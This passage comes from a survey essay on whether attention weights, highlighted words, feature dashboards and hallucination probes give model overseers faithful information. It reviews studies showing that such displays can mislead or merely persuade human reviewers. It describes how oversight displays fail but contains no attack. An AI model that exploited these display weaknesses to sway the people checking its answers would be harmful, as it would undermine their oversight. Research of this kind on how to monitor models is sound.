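This is relevant to the students' complaint that the enlarged words in their transcripts were unhelpful. Kim and Yacef chose those words with a hierarchical attention network that classified the emotion of a conversation, which is a single-text task. When Vashishth and colleagues tested this type of network, training it with equal weights changed its accuracy by at most one point, while shuffling the learned weights lowered accuracy by between 0.7 points on news and 10.7 on Yelp ratings. Nobody has run these tests on the transcript network. If it behaved like the news classifier, even a reader who read the type sizes correctly would have learned almost nothing about how it recognised anger.

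The single-text result doesn't apply to current language models, which are transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of BERT, an early transformer, layer by layer, it performed much worse, even on single texts. Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between tokens, so it can't be irrelevant. The debate about large models is whether the size of an attention weight is a good measure of the information that passes through.

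### Weight against contribution

How much a token adds to the output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. Suppose word A has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5, and word B has a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2. A adds a vector of length 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and B adds one of length 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. A display of attention weights shows A larger than B, although B contributes twice as much.

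The table adds a third word, C, with the remaining weight, and shows all three on the stretched scale from 12 to 36 points.

| Word | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution | Size by weight | Size by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 36 | 21.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 21.6 | 36 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 12 | 12 |

A and B simply swap sizes. Someone who reads the first display without any error still picks the wrong word.

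*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this way of measuring contribution and applied it to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to full stops, commas and the separator token that marks where a passage ends, but that changing the weights on the separator barely affected BERT's predictions. This is because the separator's large weights tended to go with short value vectors (a correlation of −0.69), which made its contribution small.

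For most other tokens, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.06), so the weights there were incomplete but not systematically misleading. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not lower attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's rarity was almost unrelated to its weight (0.06), so a display of weights would not show this effect.

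Direction matters too. If two vectors point in opposite directions, one cancels part of the other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include this by measuring how far each token moves the output in the direction it ends up taking:

$$c_i = w_i \times \frac{\text{length of value vector } i}{\text{length of output}} \times \cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the token's value vector and the output, and the $c_i$ sum to one. If we ignore C and the value vectors of A and B point the same way, the output has length 0.90, and A accounts for a third of it and B for two thirds. If they point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and points in B's direction. B's share is then 2 and A's is −1, so A works against the output even though it has the highest attention weight.

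In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variation in contribution among all tokens after the first. Weight and length together explained 58 per cent, and weight and direction 83 per cent. They then tested the measures on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each measure, they set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. Removing the tokens that a good measure ranks highest should do the most damage. Raw attention weights did worst on this test, adding length helped, and adding direction helped most. The measures ranked in the same order when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens instead, which should do little damage if the measure is good.

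The test suits the new measure, since the test removes value vectors and the measure counts what they add. But an auditor usually wants to know what would happen if a word had not been in the text. Contribution is a better number to display than weight, but even a perfect account of one layer's contributions can credit the wrong word. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "fluffy" also holds information from the words before it, just as in the BiLSTM.

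### Tokens that collect attention

The gap between weight and contribution is widest at the start of a text. Language models tend to give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares the first token to a bias, a quantity that doesn't depend on the content of the text. The first token that stood out in the displays by Škrlj and colleagues may have been an attention sink.

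*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary token's in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector a tenth of the usual length, it contributes 0.08, less than half the 0.2 contributed by a single ordinary token with the remaining weight. A display of weights would print the sink at full size and everything else small.

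One explanation is that the sink gives a head somewhere harmless to put its attention when no other token is relevant, since the weights must still sum to one. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models use the sink to avoid mixing too much information between tokens.

The first token affects the model's predictions, so the obvious fix of leaving it out of the display and rescaling the rest would hide part of how the model works. In the models that Mudarisov and colleagues examined, the first token's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone saw the same in Llama-3.1-8B, and when they shrank that vector towards zero, the model steadily got worse at predicting text. They think the vector cancels the small, meaningless contributions that build up when a head attends weakly to many words.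 A large first word therefore does correspond to something in the model, but it doesn't mean that the model found the opening word important.

### Averaging over heads

All of this concerns single heads, but a display for non-experts usually has to merge hundreds of them. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry show how merging can go wrong. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that he had made three field goals, from 27, 21 and 25 yards.

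One head, the fourth in layer 19, attended strongly to exactly those three numbers in the report. Two others attended to text with no apparent connection to the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score. In an invented example with three heads, if one useful head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and two irrelevant heads each give "Stadium" 0.4, the averages are 0.20 for "21" and 0.27 for "Stadium".

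To learn how much weight to give each head, they removed random parts of the input, measured how much less likely the model's original answer became, and fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of attention predicted that drop. In the example, coefficients of 1 for the useful head and 0 for the others would give "21" a score of 0.6 and "Stadium" a score of 0. Fitting takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one run.

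The resulting scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that remove text dozens of times for every new example, and better than gradients. Plain averages were reasonably good for some models and poor for others, including Phi-3.5-mini. Attention therefore contains enough information for faithful scores, but a tool has to find out which heads supply it, separately for each model. A display that averages over all heads could be accurate for one model and misleading for another, and readers couldn't tell which from the display.

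### Changing attention on purpose

By 2026 the usual advice was to intervene on attention heads instead of just reading their weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), for example, concludes that raw attention weights are not enough to show what causes an output. The simplest intervention is to raise the attention on some words and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

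Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small models. These words matter to at least some models. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at most distances. Adding commas at clause boundaries also helped the models predict later words. Adding a constant to these words' attention scores before the softmax raised their weights by 16 to 24 per cent, but this had no effect on two models. A third may have got slightly worse, and the results for OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive.

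This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The increase was small, from an average weight of about 1.1 per cent to 1.3 or 1.4. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for words five tokens back, while the missing effects concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, and they ran the two Llama models with only two random seeds each. Shuffling all the weights, as Vashishth and colleagues did, severely degrades a transformer's performance. Both results fit the view that attention is necessary but that a somewhat larger weight on a word needn't mean a larger influence.

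The tests on current architectures all used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those larger models. The arithmetic of weights and value vectors still applies to any model with standard attention.

### When attention follows the writer's capitals

Readers who think a large word is one the writer emphasized have misread what size represents, however informative the attention weights are. They can still be right about the writer's emphasis, because emphasis in a text can attract the model's attention. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the letter case of a prompt.

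The researchers took questions from standard benchmarks, put the passage relevant to the answer in capitals, and averaged the attention over all layers and heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, capitals raised the attention on the passage by 2.06 percentage points when the rest of the text was in normal case, and by 2.05 when it was in lower case. Capitalising only the first letter of each word had little effect. Capitals affected attention in all seven ordinary text models, to different degrees, but had almost no effect in two text models that reason at length before answering.

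More attention did not reliably mean better answers. Alternating capital and lower-case letters, as in "wRoNg", drew even more attention than full capitals, up to 2.77 points in the Qwen model, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points in that model and up to 14 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Full capitals against a lower-case background raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 1.85 points. If attention measured useful influence, the alternating letters would have helped most.

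Dillitzer and colleagues think that models learn in training to treat capitals as a sign of importance. Tokenization could also explain part of the effect. Tokenizers often split unusual spellings into more pieces, and a passage with more tokens can collect more total attention even if each token gets no more than before. Alternating case, which probably causes the most splitting, also produced the largest increase. They reject this explanation because the effect appeared with several kinds of tokenizer, but all of them may split words in capitals more than ordinary words. Comparing only words that keep the same number of tokens would show whether splitting contributes to the effect.

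The effect would also be hard for most readers to notice on a fixed scale from 12 to 36 points. If the display gave the whole passage one size, 2 percentage points of attention would add about half a point of type. A scale stretched to fit each text could make the effect much more visible.

Suppose someone types "I NEVER opened that file" to a chat model, and an attention display enlarges "NEVER". A reader who believes that size shows the writer's emphasis will correctly conclude that the writer stressed this word. The capitals may even have helped to make it large. If the next message contains "never" in lowercase and the display enlarges it for some other reason, the same reader will be just as confident but may be wrong. The reader could go through many messages before noticing a mistake, and each correct guess would look like evidence that they understood the display.

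## Do highlighted words help people judge a model, or only persuade them?

Someone who checks a model must decide, for example, whether to pass an answer along or approve the model for use. Highlighted words help if they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people accept more answers of both kinds, the highlights have only persuaded them. In most of the experiments below, highlights did little to improve people's accuracy, and in several they made people accept more wrong answers. Highlights helped most when they marked words worth checking and readers had some way to check them.

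### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked online workers to decide whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, with around 100 people in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw a model's verdict and its confidence, and some also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model. People working alone got 82 per cent right, and the model got 84. Those who saw the verdict and confidence got 89 per cent. Those who also saw highlights got 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

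Highlights did seem to matter once Bansal and colleagues looked separately at the cases the model got right and those it got wrong. People who saw highlights did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The same happened with law-school admission questions, where people saw short written arguments instead of highlights.

Book reviews were an exception, where highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on books without help, and the researchers suspect that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing such obvious mistakes. Participants could learn this because they found out the correct answer after every review.

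Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer with a confidence rating, with sources or with neither. The additions slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was correct. Auditors rarely find out whether an answer is correct, so they are usually left with their first impression.

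Average accuracy can hide persuasion, because models are usually right. Let $m$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $\Delta R$ the change in how many right answers people accept, and $\Delta W$ the change in how many wrong ones they accept. For yes-or-no decisions,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = m\,\Delta R - (1-m)\,\Delta W$$

Suppose a display makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the model is right 84 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises by 3.4 points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy stays the same if the model is right half the time, and falls by 3 points if it is right only 20 per cent of the time. An auditor given a batch of suspicious answers may be close to the last case.

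*HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts in a question that support its answer. It estimates that these highlights make people an average of 3.33 points more accurate at checking answers across 17 datasets and five models. The estimate combines people's accuracy on right and wrong answers as the formula above does, and the models were right at least 80 per cent of the time on most datasets. The estimated gain could therefore be positive even if highlights made people worse at catching wrong answers.

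### Marking the doubtful words

Newer displays highlight the words in an answer that may be wrong, which should make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who had a degree but no medical job. Each answered eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the prepared answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

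A quarter of the participants saw the answers with no indication of the model's uncertainty. The second group saw the words highlighted in red, with darker red where the model was less certain. The third saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, and the fourth saw a map of the arguments for and against the answer, each with an uncertainty score.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct |
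|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Red words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| One bar | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Map of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

Showing words in red raised overall acceptance of the model's answers from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, and neither of the other displays changed it significantly. Acceptance rose almost equally for right and wrong answers, so accuracy stayed about the same. If the model had been right 84 per cent of the time, the same increases in acceptance would have raised accuracy by about 4 points and made the display look helpful.

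The increase in acceptance was modest, and Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays on about ten measures each, so the result needs to be replicated. But these figures show no sign that red words helped people catch mistakes.

Villavicencio and colleagues think the marks of doubt made people accept more because marking individual words reassures readers. This is plausible given how they calculated the scores. A word's score is one minus the probability that the model gave it, so it measures doubt about the wording. If the model gives "usually" and "often" a probability of 0.5 each, whichever it prints will be fairly red, though both may be true. If it gives the wrong drug's name a probability of 0.95, the name will be almost white, and a reader may take the lack of colour as a sign that it is correct.

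Highlighting can also make people more confident when they shouldn't be. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways to stop people from relying on a language model too much or too little. Participants who saw uncertain words highlighted gained more confidence when they relied on the model wrongly than when they relied on it appropriately (p = 0.03), even though they rated this display lower than the control condition in every category.

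A display that people like may not help them judge a model. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a display that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and highlighting increased their trust in the model. But the researchers had written the answers and scores by hand, and higher trust doesn't show that people made better decisions.

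Highlights can also make people too suspicious. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which marking uncertain passages led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones. The marking made people harder to persuade without improving their judgement.

The best result for highlighted uncertainty comes from a shopping task in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). Online workers used a language-model search tool to compare pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to total length. One group saw low-confidence numbers highlighted in red, another also saw high-confidence numbers in green, and a third saw no highlighting. The colours helped people spot wrong figures and make better choices. The task depended on those figures, so anyone who saw a red one knew what to look up. Readers learn much less from red scattered over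 the words of a medical answer.

Even a correct mark is of little use to someone who can't tell what is wrong with the marked word. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) asked people who knew only the language of the original to decide whether a Spanish translation was safe to share, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback. Their decisions improved significantly when they saw the Spanish translated back into their own language, a table of questions and answers, or an explanation from a language model. Highlighted errors were the only feedback that didn't help. Participants could see where the translation might be wrong but couldn't tell whether the mistake mattered.

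### Did readers misunderstand the display?

Highlights may fail because readers misread them, because the scores behind them are poor, or because readers stop checking for themselves. A better legend would fix only the first problem and better scores would fix only the second, so the remedy depends on which problem an experiment has found.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked 197 people with machine learning experience what a model's displays meant. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The displays were charts, not highlighted text, and one axis of each chart was a score for how much a feature, such as age, contributed to the prediction. At most 5.6 per cent of participants could describe this axis accurately, and about half did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for people's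 actual incomes, even though a tutorial was available.

Kaur and colleagues gave about half of the participants scrambled charts, which showed the least important features as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did. Across all the groups, about two thirds thought it was ready.

The researchers also watched 11 data scientists work with charts for a dataset with deliberate faults. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned it. One said they didn't know why the spike was there, but added that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

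People who read a display correctly may still hesitate to act on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal-recognition software. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's labels and heatmaps showing which parts of each photograph influenced the label, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One faulty model had learned to rely on the background instead of the dog.

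With two of the three heatmap methods, the sound model got a median rating of 4 and the background model a 2. With the third, integrated gradients, both got a 3. Most participants noticed that the background model's heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They more firmly rejected models that gave wrong labels, mainly because of the labels.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps. That seems too harsh for the two methods where the median fell from 4 to 2. However, every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how well people would have done without them.

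Misreading could also have affected the medical experiment. It marked uncertain words with red backgrounds much like the ones Schuff and colleagues used, where dark red meant importance. A reader who confused the two meanings would take the most uncertain words for the strongest evidence. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because participants had a tutorial and comprehension questions and could see a word's exact uncertainty by pointing at it. But the questions after the task covered only trust and experience, so they didn't check whether participants had understood what red meant.

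Even a plain label can be ambiguous. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about chatbots that state their confidence. Some took 85 per cent confidence as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One misread high confidence as a sign that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

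### Did the highlights mark the wrong words?

Researchers can test whether the scores cause the problem by changing only the scores. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) did this with 173 online workers and models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed how the model would classify a review, then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classification flipped, without changing what the review said about the stay. They practised on 20 reviews, with or without highlights, and were then tested on 10 reviews without highlights. The highlights could therefore help on the test only if participants had learned something from them during practice.

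For the transformer BERT, Arora and colleagues compared showing no highlights with showing highlights based on integrated gradients or on LIME, which fits a simple model to BERT's behaviour on slightly altered versions of one review. They also trained a simple model, with one fixed weight per word, to imitate BERT across thousands of hotel reviews. One group saw these weights as highlights, and another saw the same highlights plus lists of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each verdict.

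| Help during practice | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts flipped in practice | Verdicts flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Imitation model's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No kind of help made people significantly better at guessing the verdict. Integrated gradients helped them flip verdicts while the highlights were visible, but not afterwards. Only the group with word lists did clearly better in the test. The weights alone may have helped too, but the gain fell short of the usual significance threshold.

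The most likely explanation for LIME's failure is that it highlighted the wrong words. Editing the words it highlighted lowered the model's confidence less than editing words highlighted by the other methods. People ignoring the highlights can't explain the failure, because the first word participants replaced came from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review in 67 per cent of cases. Participants could also watch the confidence change as they typed, so they would soon have noticed if they had misunderstood the colours.

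The most useful scores came from the imitation model, though they were not obviously the most faithful. That model gives a word the same weight in every review, whereas BERT's response to a word depends on its context. People benefited from learning which words usually went with "fake" or "genuine". For an auditor who wants to predict or manipulate a model, a list of its general patterns may be more useful than a highlighted page.

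Programmers benefited from better scores too. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers work with code that a model had suggested. The code was either plain, highlighted where tokens had the lowest probability, or highlighted where a second model predicted that programmers would make edits. Highlighting the predicted edits led to faster work and more targeted edits. Highlighting low-probability tokens did not, perhaps because a variable's name can have a low probability when any name would do. The medical experiment used the same kind of probability score, which may partly explain why its red words failed.

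Better highlights don't always make much difference, though. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professional translators who corrected machine translations in two language directions. It compared automatic highlights with highlights of errors that people had marked. The differences were modest, which suggests that poor scores weren't the main obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues found something similar with the beer reviews. They replaced the model's highlights with a convincing phrase that one of them had picked out for each verdict. These phrases were more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. The share of participants who found the explanations useful rose from 38 to 53 per cent, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

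### Did readers stop checking?

To see whether people stop checking a model's answers, researchers have to record what people do before deciding. Villavicencio and colleagues logged every link people followed and every web search they made. People who saw no uncertainty information followed a link on about 56 per cent of questions and searched the web on about 34 per cent. For people who saw the map of arguments, the figures were about 32 and 25 per cent. This second group did not accept more of the model's answers, but they seem to have used the map in place of outside sources.

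Red words had the opposite pattern, raising acceptance without a significant drop in the use of links or searches. Some participants described the red words as a guide to what needed attention, while others called them "visual noise". If participants checked as much as before and still accepted more wrong answers, either the checks did not help them or the colours had already persuaded them. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the answers right, no better than chance.

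In the beer and book experiments, the evidence about checking is self-reported. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the model's help and coded 409 of the replies. Twenty-nine people said they used the explanations to skim the text faster, and 17 said they used them to check the model's reasoning. The same highlights can therefore replace reading for one person and help another check the model.

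Giving people something to check an answer against helps them judge it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether a model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Unlike a highlight or an explanation, which refers readers back to the model's own words, a source gives them evidence from outside the model.

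*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that directs people's checking. It groups the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains what is wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people used both this tool and plain confidence marks to check long answers, with a limit on how much they could check. With the tool, they checked more efficiently, focused their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study had no condition without marks, so it doesn't show whether plain marks are better than none.

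The next table compares what five of the experiments can say about the three explanations.

| Study | Asked what the display meant | Compared different scores | Recorded checking or use of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | yes | real and scrambled charts | only in the 11 observed sessions |
| Bansal and colleagues | no | highlights chosen by a model and by a person | people's own accounts |
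| Arora and colleagues | no | four kinds of help | every edit |
| Adebayo and colleagues | only whether the heatmap looked as expected | three methods | people's stated reasons |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | only before the task | no | links and searches |

None of these five studies combined a question about meaning, a change of scores and a log of checking in one experiment on text, so most of the failures with highlighted words have more than one possible cause. Kaur and colleagues come closest to covering all three, but they used charts of tabular data. For highlighted text, Arora and colleagues make the best case that poor scores were to blame, because they saw people follow the highlights and fail.

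### Do experts do better?

Direct comparisons between experts and lay people are rare. Kaur and colleagues did not include lay people, but their participants varied in experience. Those who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, though this correlation was weak (−0.27). The researchers had not planned any of these analyses. One participant with four years of experience looked at scrambled charts and saw no "red flags", while another with two months worried about the spike in the ages.

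Highlights did not reliably help the 42 translators, all of whom were professionals. The effect of the highlights depended on the type of text, the language and how fast the translator worked. Expertise in a task therefore doesn't guarantee that highlights will be useful, perhaps because a professional would have found many of the errors anyway.

Expertise in the subject and expertise in models may help in different ways. The programmers could tell whether a highlighted piece of code was wrong, and fix it, without knowing how the model had produced it. Most participants in the medical experiment could not judge highlighted claims this way. A nurse who knows nothing about language models might learn more from red words in a medical answer than a data scientist would. The data scientist might be quicker to notice that the scores measure uncertainty about wording. None of these experiments compared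 two such groups on the same answers.

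## How far does this apply to the tools that overseers see today?

A nurse checking a medical answer and a data scientist debugging a model would rarely use the same tool. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, build most displays of a model's internal workings, mainly for each other. Tools from 2025 and 2026 mostly colour tokens and seldom resize words. The colour can stand for an attention weight, the strength of an internal pattern, the probability of a mistake or the presence of a clickable note. A newcomer therefore has more possible meanings to confuse than the students who read enlarged words as louder.

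### Attention heads, one at a time

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a viewer for attention heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) use it to work out what individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do across a large collection of texts. The main view colours each token by the largest attention weight it gives to any token. Pointing at a token shows where its weights go, and pressing T recolours the text by the largest weight each token receives.

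The default view colours the word the head is processing, but a newcomer would expect it to colour the word that supplied the information. In "the fluffy blue monster", the head gives "fluffy" a weight of 0.50 when it processes "monster", and the default view shades "monster" according to that weight. To find out that "fluffy" supplied the information, the reader has to point at "monster" or press T. Someone who thinks a strong colour marks a word the model relied on would wrongly credit "monster". In one published example, a poem, "gleam" has the strongest colour. The head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and Luger and colleagues traced the link to the vowel sound that the two words share.

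The shade doesn't measure the total amount of attention either. Each token's weights sum to one, so the largest weight shows only how concentrated the attention is. A token that puts a weight of 0.9 on one other token looks dark, while a token that puts 0.25 on each of four looks pale, although their total attention is the same.

Even a reader who knows all this can draw the wrong conclusion about what a head does. Earlier research had identified a head that measures the width of the current line of text. In HeadVis, the same head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". Researchers knew another head as one that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seems to help the model repeat relevant content of many kinds.

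Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They base this on earlier studies and a few heads they examined closely, so "rarely" is an impression and not a measured rate. The finding still matters to auditors because their task is often very narrow, with one transcript and one suspicion to check.

Looking at more texts helps, but it doesn't always reveal the rule. The head that connects the parts of a year does so strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. This limit wasn't visible in the attention patterns, and the researchers found it by trying one year after another in the same prompt.

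Sometimes the words on the page can't explain the attention at all. One attention head picks out places that don't fit. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences claiming that five cities were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Anyone who saw only the coloured text could reasonably dismiss the "a" as noise.

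HeadVis is a tool for specialists, but anyone can now open it on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the site offers it for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Orange lines run from the selected token to the earlier tokens it attends to, and grey lines run to later tokens that attend to it. Users can embed a single head in another web page or share a link to it, and someone who follows that link may not have read the announcement that explains the two colours.

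### Internal features and their labels

Feature dashboards show what a pattern inside the model responds to. The patterns usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each of the model's vectors from a few of many thousands of components, called features. A dashboard shows texts in which one feature is active, shades each token by how active the feature is there, and often adds a label written by a language model.

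In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a system for finding bad labels for the 16,384 features of one such network. They shade the background of each token, "following established conventions".

A shaded token shows that the feature was active, not that it caused the answer. Readers can also easily mistake a topic for an intention. A feature for mathematics is active on words such as "integral" and "algebra", whether or not the model is calculating. If a feature were labeled "dishonesty", a newcomer could take a shaded word for a lie when the text was only discussing lying.

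Unshaded tokens can also mislead. One feature in the DECODE study was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Someone who opened only the first feature's dashboard could conclude that the model had ignored "state". The gap became obvious only when an expert read the two dashboards side by side.

The three experts who tried DECODE had one to three years of experience in interpretability. They judged whether labels fitted the shaded texts and, if not, what had gone wrong. On the features they inspected themselves, they scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against a reference set, where 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers had compiled that set with help from a language model, so a disagreement wasn't necessarily an expert's mistake.

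A label can override the colours, as it did for one expert who read the suggested description "missing" before looking at the texts. The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the label as faulty, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed their mind. The same thing happened with two more features. The two experts who looked at the texts first did not have this problem.

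*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that classifies texts as written by a person or an AI system. The aim is to let non-specialists, such as reviewers, instructors and compliance officers, use features to inspect its decisions. To explain a decision, the detector can list the features that contributed most, each with its label.

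This list is more likely to be faithful than an attention display, because the detector calculates its verdict from those features. The researchers also had a language model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. For peer reviews, the effect on the verdict correlated well with the importance the detector had given the feature (0.69 to 0.81). For more varied texts, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.62.

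The labels are less reliable. In an informal check by Dugan and colleagues, about half of the sampled labels described their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello" could get a label that mentions only "Tom". An instructor relying on that label would then look for the wrong thing in a student's essay.

A correct label can still lead someone to misjudge the amount of evidence. One feature is active on the word "potential". It appeared in 92,929 AI-written peer reviews and 15,012 human ones. If the collection held equal numbers of both, the feature is about six times as common in AI-written reviews. But suppose that only 5 per cent of the reviews an editor receives come from AI. Then only about a quarter of the reviews with this feature would be AI-written:

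$$\frac{0.05 \times 6.2}{0.05 \times 6.2 + 0.95} \approx 0.25$$

The detector does much better than this because it combines many features. But an editor who sees "potential" at the top of the list might treat that one common word as proof.

### Words that may be false

Clinicians and lawyers are more likely to encounter a display that marks doubtful words in an answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes one that uses a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors as the model writes. The probe estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. The display highlights tokens in yellow, with a stronger colour for a higher probability, and leaves those scoring below 0.4 unmarked.

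The probe was trained on labels about facts, while the red words that made people accept more medical answers were based on how sure the model was of its wording. That should make the probe's yellow marks more useful, but Obeso and colleagues measured how well the probe detects inventions, not what readers do with the marks.

A true detail could turn yellow if it is too obscure to confirm online. A language model with web search produced the training labels, and the researchers counted a detail as invented if the search turned up too little information to decide.

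White doesn't necessarily mean "true" either, since a token with a probability of 0.39 looks the same as one with 0.01. The method also doesn't target false connections between real things. In "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", the person and the drug both exist, so the probe might leave everything white.

The probe may also mark only part of an error. In a wrong phrase such as "born in 2002", the mistake may lie entirely in the last token, "02". Training increasingly rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in an invented detail, so it needn't mark the rest. A reader who sees only one piece of a made-up name marked yellow could assume the other pieces are correct.

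In long answers, the best probes caught about 70 per cent of the invented details at a threshold where they also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the supported ones. The table applies those rates to an answer with 100 checkable details.

| Invented details | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Missed | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 64% |
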